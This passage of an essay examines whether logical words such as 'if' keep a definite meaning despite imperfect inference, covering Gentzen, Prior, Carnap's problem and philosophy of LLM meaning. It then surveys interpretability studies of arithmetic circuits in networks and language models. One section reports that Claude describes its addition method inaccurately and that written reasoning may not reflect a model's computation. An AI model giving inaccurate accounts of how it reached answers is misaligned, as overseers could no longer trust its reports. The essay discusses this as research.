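In the 1930s, the logician Gerhard Gentzen gave each logical word two kinds of rule. An introduction rule states when someone may conclude a sentence containing the word, and an elimination rule states what they may conclude from one. The introduction rule for "and" lets someone who has established both p and q conclude "p and q", and the elimination rules let them conclude either part from "p and q". The introduction rule for "if" is conditional proof, which lets someone who can derive q after supposing p conclude "if p then q". The elimination rule is modus ponens. Gentzen suggested that the introduction rules in effect define the words and that the elimination rules follow from the definitions. *Inferentialism and the categoricity problem* (2009) uses the term "logical inferentialism" for the view that introduction rules, elimination rules or both fully determine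 what a logical word means.

In 1960, Arthur Prior made fun of this idea by inventing the word "tonk". Its rules allow one to infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q". Anyone who adopts both rules can go from "The valve is open" to "The valve is open tonk the moon is hollow", and then to "The moon is hollow". Nuel Belnap replied that rules define a word only if adding them to a language creates no new inferences between sentences that lack the word. The rules for "tonk" fail this test, unlike the rules for "and". So inferentialists can dismiss "tonk", but they have to admit that some sets of rules don't give a word a meaning.

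Boghossian used the view to explain how people can be entitled to reason by modus ponens, even though any argument for modus ponens would probably rely on it. *Blind Reasoning* (2003) proposes that someone unwilling to reason this way would not have the concept "if". Concepts like tonk are an exception, because having them does not entitle anyone to the inferences that come with them. On this proposal, meaning something by a word requires a willingness to make certain inferences, which raises the question of how reliable those inferences must be.

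### Perfect use and imperfect use

If people had to use "if" perfectly to mean anything by it, nobody would mean anything by it. Beginners in logic sometimes affirm the consequent, and even their teachers would lose track of a conditional with a thousand clauses.

Even if imperfect use is enough to give a logical word a definite meaning, several incompatible rules fit that use. A student's record of inferences might fit modus ponens with occasional slips, but it also fits a rule that requires exactly the inferences she made, including the mistakes. The problem would remain even if her record were perfect, because it would still fit quus-like rules that differ from modus ponens only for sentences too long for her to read. Her errors just add more candidate rules.

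An inferentialist can avoid part of the dilemma by considering which rules people treat as correct as well as which conclusions they draw. In *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, Murzi and Topey call it plausible that a logical word's contribution to truth conditions depends on our dispositions to treat its introduction and elimination rules as valid. A student can treat a rule as valid and still break it. If she affirms the consequent but withdraws her conclusion when she hears the counterexample of Socrates the warm-blooded horse, her withdrawal is better evidence of what she means by "if" than her first answer.

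The same test works for a language model if we also try it on valid arguments. If a model gives up a fallacy after seeing a counterexample but keeps a valid conclusion when a user merely objects, it is doing something like treating one rule as correct. If it gives up both equally easily, it is only agreeing with the user. Such corrections rule out some candidate meanings but still leave more than one.

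### The logician who rejects modus ponens

Vann McGee published a counterexample to modus ponens in 1985. Polls before the 1980 US presidential election put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe two things:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
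2. A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan does not win, Anderson will. But people who knew the polls had no good reason to believe this, since Carter was the likely winner if Reagan lost. McGee concluded that modus ponens can fail when the second part of a conditional is itself a conditional.

Timothy Williamson used McGee's case against Boghossian. McGee is a native speaker of English and an expert on conditionals, so it would be absurd to say he does not understand "if". Understanding the word therefore cannot require accepting every instance of modus ponens. Williamson's point holds whether or not McGee's counterexample works. If it works, nearly everyone else has been accepting invalid arguments, and if it doesn't, McGee rejects valid ones. Either way, some competent speakers are wrong about "if", even though both sides mean the same thing by it.

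Inferentialists can propose a weaker requirement that McGee meets, such as accepting modus ponens when the second part of the conditional contains no further "if". Williamson thinks that no weaker requirement will work, because an otherwise normal speaker could come to reject any inference because of some theory. He imagines a man who denies that every vixen is a vixen, because the man thinks that "every vixen" implies that there are vixens and believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist. The man's views are foolish, but he knows what "every" means. Williamson holds that a word gets its meaning from the practice of the speaker's community, and that a speaker can depart from that practice at almost any point as long as she does not depart from it everywhere.

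This removes the requirement that inferences be perfect, but it supports the case for language models less than it seems to. McGee has reasons for rejecting the inference and can explain them, whereas a model that makes mistakes with nested conditionals may have none. He also belongs to the community of English speakers. Philosophers dispute whether a model can belong to that community or borrow meanings from it.

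### Minimal rationality and charity

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that philosophers ask too much when they require believers to be perfectly logical. Checking 138 independent sentences for consistency by truth table takes 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the universe has existed. Cherniak therefore required only that someone with a set of beliefs make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate. On this view, a woman who missed a remote consequence of "If the valve is open, the tank drains" could still believe it, but not if she drew no conclusions from it at all.

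Cherniak's condition avoids the demand for perfect use because it requires only some of the correct inferences. People meet it easily, and language models appear to meet it too, at least in what they write. But the condition is too weak to single out one of the rules that fit imperfect use, since someone who makes some of the inferences that modus ponens permits also makes some of those that many rival rules permit.

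Donald Davidson's principle of charity does more to narrow the choice. Davidson imagined an interpreter who must work out what speakers of an unknown language mean and what they believe at the same time. She can do this only by assuming that they are mostly right and consistent. If she translates one of their words as "if" and they then constantly deny obvious consequences, she should suspect her translation, but a few fallacies are no reason to change it. By this standard, "modus ponens with slips" is a better interpretation of the student than a rule that includes her mistakes, because it makes sense of the corrections she accepts. Davidson admitted that several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison is less reassuring when the rules disagree with each other,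 even if only about sentences that nobody can read.

The principle of charity seems to support taking language models' words to have their English meanings, since their answers are mostly coherent when read that way. But Davidson's interpreter also observes speakers' surroundings when they accept a sentence. She shares no surroundings with a model that receives only text, so she can learn which words it puts together but cannot see it say "rain" when it rains. This matters less for "if" than for "rain", because most of the evidence for translating a word as "if" comes from how speakers connect sentences.

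### Carnap's problem

Even reasoning without mistakes would not settle the meaning of "if", as Rudolf Carnap found in *Formalization of Logic* (1943). The usual meaning of "or", "not" or "if" is its truth table, which gives the truth value of a compound sentence for every combination of truth values of its parts. Complete agreement with classical logic about which conclusions follow from which premises does not determine some of these tables.

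We can see this with an unusual assignment of truth values, in which a sentence is true if logic alone can prove it and false otherwise. Let p be "The valve is open" and q be "The moon is hollow". Logic alone can't prove p, q, or the negation of either.

| Sentence | Provable | Value on this assignment | Value the truth table gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-p | no | false | true |
| p or not-p | yes | true | false |
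| p or q | no | false | false |
| if p then q | no | false | true |
| p and q | no | false | false |

The last column applies the ordinary truth table to the values the assignment gives to the parts. Since p and "not-p" are both false here, the table for "or" makes "p or not-p" false, but the assignment makes it true.

Yet every valid inference preserves truth on this assignment. If the premises of a valid argument are all true in this sense, they are all provable, so the conclusion is provable too, and therefore true. Someone who spoke this way, with a silent "it is provable that" before each sentence, would accept the same arguments as everyone else, even though "and" is the only word in the table that keeps its usual meaning.

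*On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants* (Raatikainen, 2008) describes a second kind of deviant assignment, which makes every sentence true. No argument can then lead from truth to falsehood, because nothing is false. Raatikainen concludes that Carnap's result seriously challenges inferentialism, but he does not claim that the result refutes it.

Raatikainen shows that we cannot supply the missing facts by stating that "p" is true if and only if p, and false if and only if not-p. Philosophers who hold that there is nothing more to truth than this often sympathise with inferentialism, but the statement leaves open whether a sentence can be both true and false. Adding that no true sentence is false does not help, because "no" is a form of negation, and the meaning of negation is what we were trying to settle.

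### Proposed repairs

The most popular solution adds rules for denial. Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt proposed that the meaning of a logical word depends on what speakers reject as well as what they accept. Someone who rejects p and rejects q must reject "p or q", and someone who accepts p must reject "not-p". If it is correct to reject exactly the false sentences, the first rule excludes the assignment based on provability, because that assignment would require people to reject "p or not-p". The second rule excludes the assignment that makes everything true. This approach requires denial to be a basic act, not just the assertion of a negation. People plausibly perform this act when they shake their heads. A language model can print "No", but it is as hard to say whether it thereby rejects anything as it is to say whether it asserts anything.

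Carnap's own remedy allows an argument to have several conclusions, and counts it as valid if at least one of them must be true whenever the premises are. The inference from "p or q" to the pair p, q is then valid, so "p or q" cannot be true when both p and q are false. Critics object that people rarely reason to several conclusions, and that understanding "at least one of them" requires already understanding "or".

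Another repair requires the truth value of a compound sentence to depend only on the values of its parts. The assignment based on provability breaks this requirement, because it makes "p or not-p" true and "p or q" false even though all of their parts are false. If at least one sentence is false, the requirement fixes the truth table for "not". Any provable sentence T is true. "Not-T" must then be false, because a contradiction implies every sentence, and so every sentence would be true. If "not" also turned falsehoods into falsehoods, "not-not-T" would be false, but logic can prove it. So "not" must turn falsehoods into truths. The weakness of this repair is that we assume the requirement about meaning rather than derive it from the inferences. Many philosophers also doubt that the English word "if" has a truth table.

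Another proposal is to read the rules more strictly. Conditional proof starts from the claim that q follows from p, and Murzi and Topey count an assignment as satisfying that claim if it makes p false or q true. They call a rule locally valid if every assignment that satisfies its starting claims also satisfies its result. The assignment based on provability makes both p and "if p then q" false, so it satisfies the starting claim but not the result, and requiring local validity rules it out. This requirement doesn't rule out the assignment that makes everything true, which needs separate treatment. It is also unclear whether people read the rule this way, since they learn to conclude "if p then q" when they have derived q from p, not whenever p is false.

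Some logicians think no repair is necessary. Koslow reports that Alonzo Church saw no defect in the usual formulation of logic and thought we could simply avoid the deviant interpretations. *A Note on Carnap's Result and the Connectives* (Haze, 2018) suggests that proof rules encode much of what logical words mean, though not by restricting the possible truth values.

Carnap's problem applies equally to a perfect logician and a flawless machine, so it gives no reason to think that people's logical words have definite meanings and models' words do not. It also means that removing every fallacy from a model's reasoning would not by itself give its "or" the usual truth table.

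### Meaning handed on from human texts

A name can keep its reference no matter how badly its user reasons. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) gives the example of Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. If she then asks who Obama is, her question is about him, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. On Kripke's account, this is because someone once gave Obama his name and other people passed it on in a chain that reached Martha. Each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, so a man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not continue the chain.

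Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. He argues that a speaker's intention matters only because it keeps the use of a name continuous, and that a model's design does the same, because training makes the model use words as people used them in its training texts. He extends the argument to words such as "water", "gold" and "money", whose reference people can fix by pointing to samples.

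The argument does not cover logical words as it stands, because nobody ever pointed to a sample of "if". But Koch requires a sample only to explain how a word first gets its reference. His account of how a word is passed on could apply to any word that already has a meaning, so if English speakers have given "if" a meaning, by whatever means, training could pass it on to a model.

However, passing on "if" would require more than passing on a name. Martha still refers to Obama despite her false belief, but using "if" as other people do seems to involve drawing roughly the same inferences. A model that concluded from "If the valve is open, the tank drains" that the valve is open would be treating "if" like "and", so it would not be continuing other people's use of the word. It could still be continuing that use if it made only occasional slips, much as McGee does.

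Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that Koch leaves out logical words and offers an account meant to cover every word. He relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Someone who does not understand Swahili can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Green says that dust on a countertop that happened to form the same letters would not be words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so he concludes that their words have their usual meanings, whether or not the models grasp them.

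In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that phatic acts require intentions too. A speaker who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" has not said "go". Similarly, if Koch utters the invented name "Buguhajorishka" at random and someone somewhere has that name, he has not referred to that person, however good his grammar is.

The example of the cough is less damaging to Green's account than Koch supposes. Koch's own account lets a model's design replace intention, and Green's could too, because a model's output comes from a mechanism sensitive to grammar and a cough does not. The invented name is a good objection to Green's account of names, but it does not apply to "if", which has no bearer that a speaker could fail to be connected to. Logical words are difficult for Green for a different reason. "And" and "or" can occur in almost all the same places in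 a sentence, so sensitivity to grammar cannot explain why a word means one rather than the other. Green has to rely on the English language to explain that difference, and can use sensitivity to grammar only to explain why the output is English.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words refer because of their history of use among people. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that such a history does not generally explain why a word refers to what it does. If Ostertag is right, Koch needs more than the fact that a model learned its words from human texts, and he tries to provide it by appealing to the model's design.

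### Designers who want true sentences

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that a model's sentences can be true or false but rejects Koch's explanation. It argues that the model does not join any chain of communication, because training uses human texts only as data about which words follow which. A researcher might likewise count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what the books are about. On this view, the model's sentences have meaning because its designers built it to produce true and relevant ones. Similarly, a thermostat can display the true sentence "The temperature is 70.3 F" although it has no intentions.

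The objection to Koch partly fails because his claim concerns what models are built to do, not how they process text. The essay also uses ChatGPT's answers to support its account of training, but ChatGPT attributed them to published descriptions rather than introspection, so they add little to those descriptions.

The essay doesn't discuss logical words, but its proposal extends to them more easily than Koch's does. The designers want whole sentences to be true, and a conditional sentence cannot be true unless "if" means something. The proposal also allows for mistakes. A badly adjusted thermostat displays a false temperature rather than a true one in some other language, and similarly a model that draws an invalid conclusion has made a reasoning error in English. But the proposal cannot explain how the designers' own "if" came to have a definite meaning, so Carnap's and Kripke's problems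 still arise for people.

### "And" in a circuit

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all of these accounts in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on an occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker has in mind. Even the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English. These intentions need not be conscious. For the bat sentence, it is enough that a thought about the animal causes the speaker to say it.

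Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even such implicit intentions, partly because they think a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the list of numbers the network starts with, but attention then changes the list based on the surrounding words. They also argue that any set of such lists can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. This is a better argument, but it seems to apply equally to patterns of activity in a brain.

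Unlike Koch, they discuss logical words directly. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the meaning of "and" comes from its introduction and elimination rules and that a model conforms to them. But they reply that an AND-gate conforms to the same pattern, since it gives a high voltage only if both inputs are high, and nobody thinks it expresses the thought "p and q". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the items it joins can be true or false. In their view, nothing in a model's output can be true or false, so its "and" is meaningless too.

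Such a gate supports their point even more strongly than they claim. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. We cannot tell from its physical behaviour which reading to choose.

But the argument makes the meaning of "and" depend on the meaning of the other words. If Koch is right that a model's "water" and "Obama" refer, some of the sentences in the blanks may well be true or false, and this objection to "and" having a meaning no longer applies. One could then combine the two approaches, so that nouns get their meaning from human use and logical words get theirs from the way the model connects sentences. This combination would still face Carnap's problem, and the model's errors would matter to the meaning of its logical words in a way that they don't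 for its nouns.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning as a useful pretence. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell an English sentence, people read it as English although they know the ant said nothing. The meaning they attribute to it is "ersatz". The pretence is useful because reading a model's answer in the most sensible way often gives people true beliefs.

Other philosophers compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces copies with the same meaning as the original. The copies have derived content, which is the meaning a sign gets from how people use or intend it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have derived content but don't accept that a model's output does. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as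 English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, and would print the same marks for both communities. Derived content depends on whether the process preserves the words and the ways people combine them. A model does this less strictly than a photocopier, since it writes new sentences, but people also write new sentences with words they have borrowed.

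Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also consider the output meaningful, without revising the theory of human language. They point out that even people sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind. A man who writes "if" when he meant to write "unless" has still written a conditional, and his readers can tell him that it is false.

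### The sentence on the screen and the state inside

The sentences a model prints keep their meaning even when its inferences are imperfect. Suppose a model prints, "If the valve is open, the tank drains. The tank drains. So the valve is open." Readers call this invalid because they take "if" in its English sense. If the model's errors had changed the meaning of its "if", the argument might be valid in the new sense, and then there would be no error. So readers who accuse the model of a fallacy already assume that its sentences mean what they would mean if a person had written them. Even if this meaning is only a pretence, readers who share the pretence will agree about which arguments are valid. Whether English "if" has a fully definite meaning depends on people, not on the model.

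Imperfect inference casts more doubt on the meaning of a state inside the model than on the meaning of an English word, because English speakers have no convention about what a pattern of numbers inside a network means. If such a pattern stands for "if", it must do so because of what causes it, what it does, or what training selected it to do. For a logical word, what the pattern does matters most. A pattern that stands for "if p then q" should combine with one that stands for p to produce one that stands for q, whatever p and q are about.

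A word such as "if" can keep its role in a model's inferences even if the model makes occasional random errors and fails on inferences that are too long, just as a model with those limits can still follow a rule. But a model that relies entirely on separate associations may have no internal pattern with such a role. Nothing inside it would then mean "if", even though it uses the word correctly in nearly every sentence. People can read a written chain of thought as English, and the model also computes with it. The text could have a clear meaning for readers even if the model didn't use that meaning to reach its answer.

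Finding a pattern in a language model with exactly the inferential role of "or" would not show that it has the usual truth table, because Carnap's deviant assignments of truth values also fit perfect inference. The same would be true of a state in a woman's brain with that role. To conclude that the state has the usual truth table, a neuroscientist would have to look beyond the inferences, perhaps at what the woman is prepared to deny.

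## What circuits inside models compute when they add or infer

Researchers have to examine a model's computations to find out whether it has an internal pattern that works as "if" or "plus" should. They usually look for a circuit, which Millière and Buckner define as the part of a network that is causally responsible for its behavior on some task. They know most about arithmetic, because every sum has one right answer and a short program can produce thousands of test questions. Although addition is not a rule of inference, researchers can ask of it, as of modus ponens, whether a network that gets many cases right handles them all by one rule.

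Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. For example, a researcher may be able to work out the last digit of a sum from the numbers a layer produces, even though the network does not use that digit. To show that it does, she has to change those numbers and see whether the answer changes as her explanation predicts. She can delete a component's contribution (ablation) or replace it with the contribution the same component made for a different input (patching).

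### Adding by rotation

The best understood circuit is in a small network that only adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total that reaches 113 or more, as a clock does with 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly began to get nearly all of the others right too.

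The network turns numbers into angles. Modulo 5, for example, the five numbers lie 72° apart on a circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn and 144°, and 2 lies at 144°. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it cannot simply add the angles. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where w is 72° in the example:

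cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c lies where the two rotations end. For 3 + 4, the scores are as follows.

| Answer c | Angle between c and the end of the rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.31 |
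| 4 | 144° | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, a single circle would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of 113. Adding the scores from all five circles with equal weight gives that wrong answer 1.4 and the right answer 5.

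Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The network did much worse when they removed any of the five from the scores, but slightly better when they removed everything else, so its performance did not depend on the remainder.

They also traced how the circuit developed. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotating mechanism grew, but performance on both training and new pairs stayed flat. The network began to succeed on new pairs only when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Its answers to the training questions therefore stayed correct for thousands of passes while it shifted from recalling them to calculating them.

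Since the network accepts only 113 numbers, the researchers could check every pair it can receive. This rules out a quus-like function that agrees with the network on the checked pairs but differs on unchecked ones. The complete table still leaves two things undetermined. The first is which number each token stands for. If we relabel every number n as 2n modulo 113, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and every other entry also remains a correct sum. The second is whether a wrong entry would be a mistake or part of the rule, which was Kripke's point about machines.

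### Different routes to the same sum

Networks can produce the same complete and correct table by different methods. The method that Nanda and colleagues found is called the Clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found another in some small transformers and named it the Pizza, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). The Pizza finds the point midway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is at 252°, and doubling that gives 504°, the same position the Clock reaches.

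Researchers can tell the two methods apart by how strongly a network favours the right answer to particular sums, even when two networks produce identical tables of answers. If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, the point midway between them is close to the centre and indicates direction only weakly. A Pizza network then has to rely on its other circles, but a Clock network does not have this problem.

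Changing the training settings can change which circuit a network learns, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). In one study it reviews, networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. These differences don't show that some of the networks only seem to add. A child who counts on her fingers and an accountant who carries digits use different methods, but both add. A difference in algorithm is a reason to doubt that a system follows a rule only if it would lead to different answers for some inputs.

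Work on multiplication suggests that researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a rule that is there. Modulo 5, 3 × 4 and 3 + 4 both leave 2, so this case alone can't distinguish a network that multiplies from one that adds. When researchers analysed networks that multiply, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies and concluded that the algorithm was less orderly than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition.

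The remedy is to describe each number by its exponent. Modulo 5, 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, we add the exponents 3 and 2, subtract 4 because the powers repeat every four steps, and get 2¹, which is 2. Under this description, the multiplication network also adds on circles, and only a few frequencies matter. A researcher may therefore fail to find a rule in a network only because they used the wrong coordinates.

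### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, and their circuits are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models questions such as 226 − 68, in which each number was a single token, and patched one component at a time to find those that affected the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the resulting circuit accounted for 96% of performance, measured by the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough in each of the middle and later layers.

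Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. When the answer is 158, no single neuron computes it, but many neurons each raise its score slightly, and together they make it the highest. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorised table.

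As a test, the researchers deleted all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which the pattern applied, and generally fell less on other questions. Slightly more heuristics applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. Such an error is not random noise, because it would recur whenever someone asked the same question, but it doesn't come from a recognisable rival rule either.

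Kantamneni and Tegmark studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99, and found that each model represents a number as a point on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which gives the number's size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. When they replaced GPT-J's own representation of a number with the corresponding point on the helix, that point restored the right answer nearly as well as the original did. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

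They inferred that all three models rotate the helices for the two numbers to produce the helix for the sum, a version of the Clock, but they could not isolate the step where this rotation happens. They also allowed that a model may combine the Clock with other methods, especially Llama, in which the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. The models still made mistakes. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

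The two groups disagree more about how to describe the neurons than about what they do. One group would call a neuron that responds whenever a total ends in 3 a heuristic, while the other would say it reads a position on a circle. The description matters because a set of circles covers every pair of numbers in the same way, whereas a collection of unrelated patterns may miss some pairs. Nikankin and colleagues also admit that they sorted the neurons into categories that people find natural, which may have hidden some larger organisation.

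### Fourteen months into the year

More recent work on Llama 3.1 8B has found such an organisation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, which would suggest moving six places round the circle instead.

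The evidence comes from patching experiments, in which researchers took the model's internal state for "6 + 8 =" and put the relevant part of it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as often as it normally gets such questions right. The researchers also did the reverse, putting a state from a question about months into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of cases, the model completed the sum with the predicted total or that total plus 100, and it never answered with the name of a month.

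Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in the eighteenth layer, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that work on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow of some length, and the arrows add up to one that points to the right position on the circle. Two of the neurons deal only with whether the total is odd or even, and deleting them shifted the model's probability to neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or even instead of odd.

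Each of these neurons looks like a rule of thumb, but together they carry out a general operation, which the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can learn a procedure and apply it to different subjects, though it comes from one model and three kinds of calendar question.

The experiment also separates competence from performance more directly than a test of answers can. Llama often fails when the offset is long, such as twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the internal state from questions that Llama had answered wrongly and patched it into an ordinary sum. The model then gave the correct total 63% of the time, which for the October question is 30. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. It is not known how the model makes this conversion when it succeeds.

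After a patch from the question about August, 114 became more likely as well as 14. All six circles repeat after 100 numbers, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each. The 28 neurons alone therefore fit addition modulo 100 as well as they fit ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds for calendar questions, and suspect that they missed some neurons that work on larger circles. The two rules compete in the way Kripke described, but we can distinguish them by experiment. Which rule we should attribute to the mechanism depends on whether we mean the 28 neurons or the whole model.

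A model can also represent numbers well without having a procedure that extends to longer ones. Barman and colleagues examined a small Llama model with additional training in arithmetic. They could read the last digits of the two numbers from its internal states, but they found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. When they improved its representations, accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of number representations in different models, reports that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. Finding circles in a network is therefore a reason to look for a Clock, but it isn't enough to establish that the network has one.

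### Claude's two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers used attribution graphs, a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that maps which internal features influence one another when a model produces a particular word. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and another that computes its last digit exactly.

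Neither the path that estimates the total nor the path that finds its last digit would be enough alone. Together they can give an exact answer, because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in a given digit. For example, if the estimate places the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. An approximate process can therefore contribute to an exact result, as it does in a digital circuit. If the estimate is too far off, the answer would probably be wrong by ten but still have the right last digit.

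The path for the last digit is also active in texts that never mention addition. The feature that handles a 6 and a 9 becomes active when the model continues a table of astronomical observations, where it has to add a duration to a starting time. It is also active in academic citations, where a journal's volume number helps to predict the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently uses one component wherever it needs to add a 6 and a 9.

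When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it. Whether a model's written reasoning generally misreports its computations is a larger question, but Claude's wrong description of its method here does not show that it failed to add. People also recognise faces and catch balls despite giving wrong accounts of how they do it.

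The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The two paths are probably part of how Claude adds, but there may be others.

### From sums to inferences

Researchers know less about circuits for logic than about circuits for arithmetic. In a syllogism such as "All valves are brass; all brass things conduct electricity; so all valves conduct electricity", the middle term, "brass", connects the other two. Millière and Buckner report that stored knowledge can override a general mechanism for syllogisms. If so, the circuit itself may not depend on content, even though the model's answers do. A researcher could test this by deleting the components that matter for arguments about valves and checking whether the model also fails on arguments about invented things such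 as blickets. If it failed only on the arguments about valves, the circuit would be specific to them.

The difference between form and content has a counterpart in arithmetic, where a letter can stand for a number. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small model that adds either numbers or letters with assigned values. Attention fetches the value of each letter, and a later part of the network does the addition, using much the same representation whether a value came from a letter or directly from the question. Modus ponens similarly requires one process to find the sentences in the places of p and q, and another to handle them in the same way whatever they are about. But the researchers trained this model on little besides this kind of addition, and a large language model may work differently.

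Claude 3.5 Haiku does something closer to an inference when a user asks for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Anthropic found that features for Texas become active first, and that the model then combines them with the information that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model reached an intermediate conclusion about the state and used it to find the capital, rather than simply recalling "Austin" as a stored answer to a question about Dallas.

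This is good evidence that the model reasons in two steps, but weaker evidence that it applies a valid form of inference. The premises came from the model's memory, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would handle invented towns and states the same way. A similar experiment on modus ponens could use a text with two conditionals, one about a valve and one about a pump. If replacing the internal state for "The valve is open" with the one for "The pump is running" changed the model's conclusion to the one about the pump, we would have reason to think that a single mechanism handles both inferences.

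### Several explanations for one network

These studies assume that a successful explanation identifies what the network is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, which take truth values and return a truth value, as "and" and "or" do. In every case, more than one explanation met the usual standards. Several circuits within a network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's response to interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

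For example, this can happen in a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two sentences is true. Suppose the network has two internal units. In the table, 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

| p | q | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

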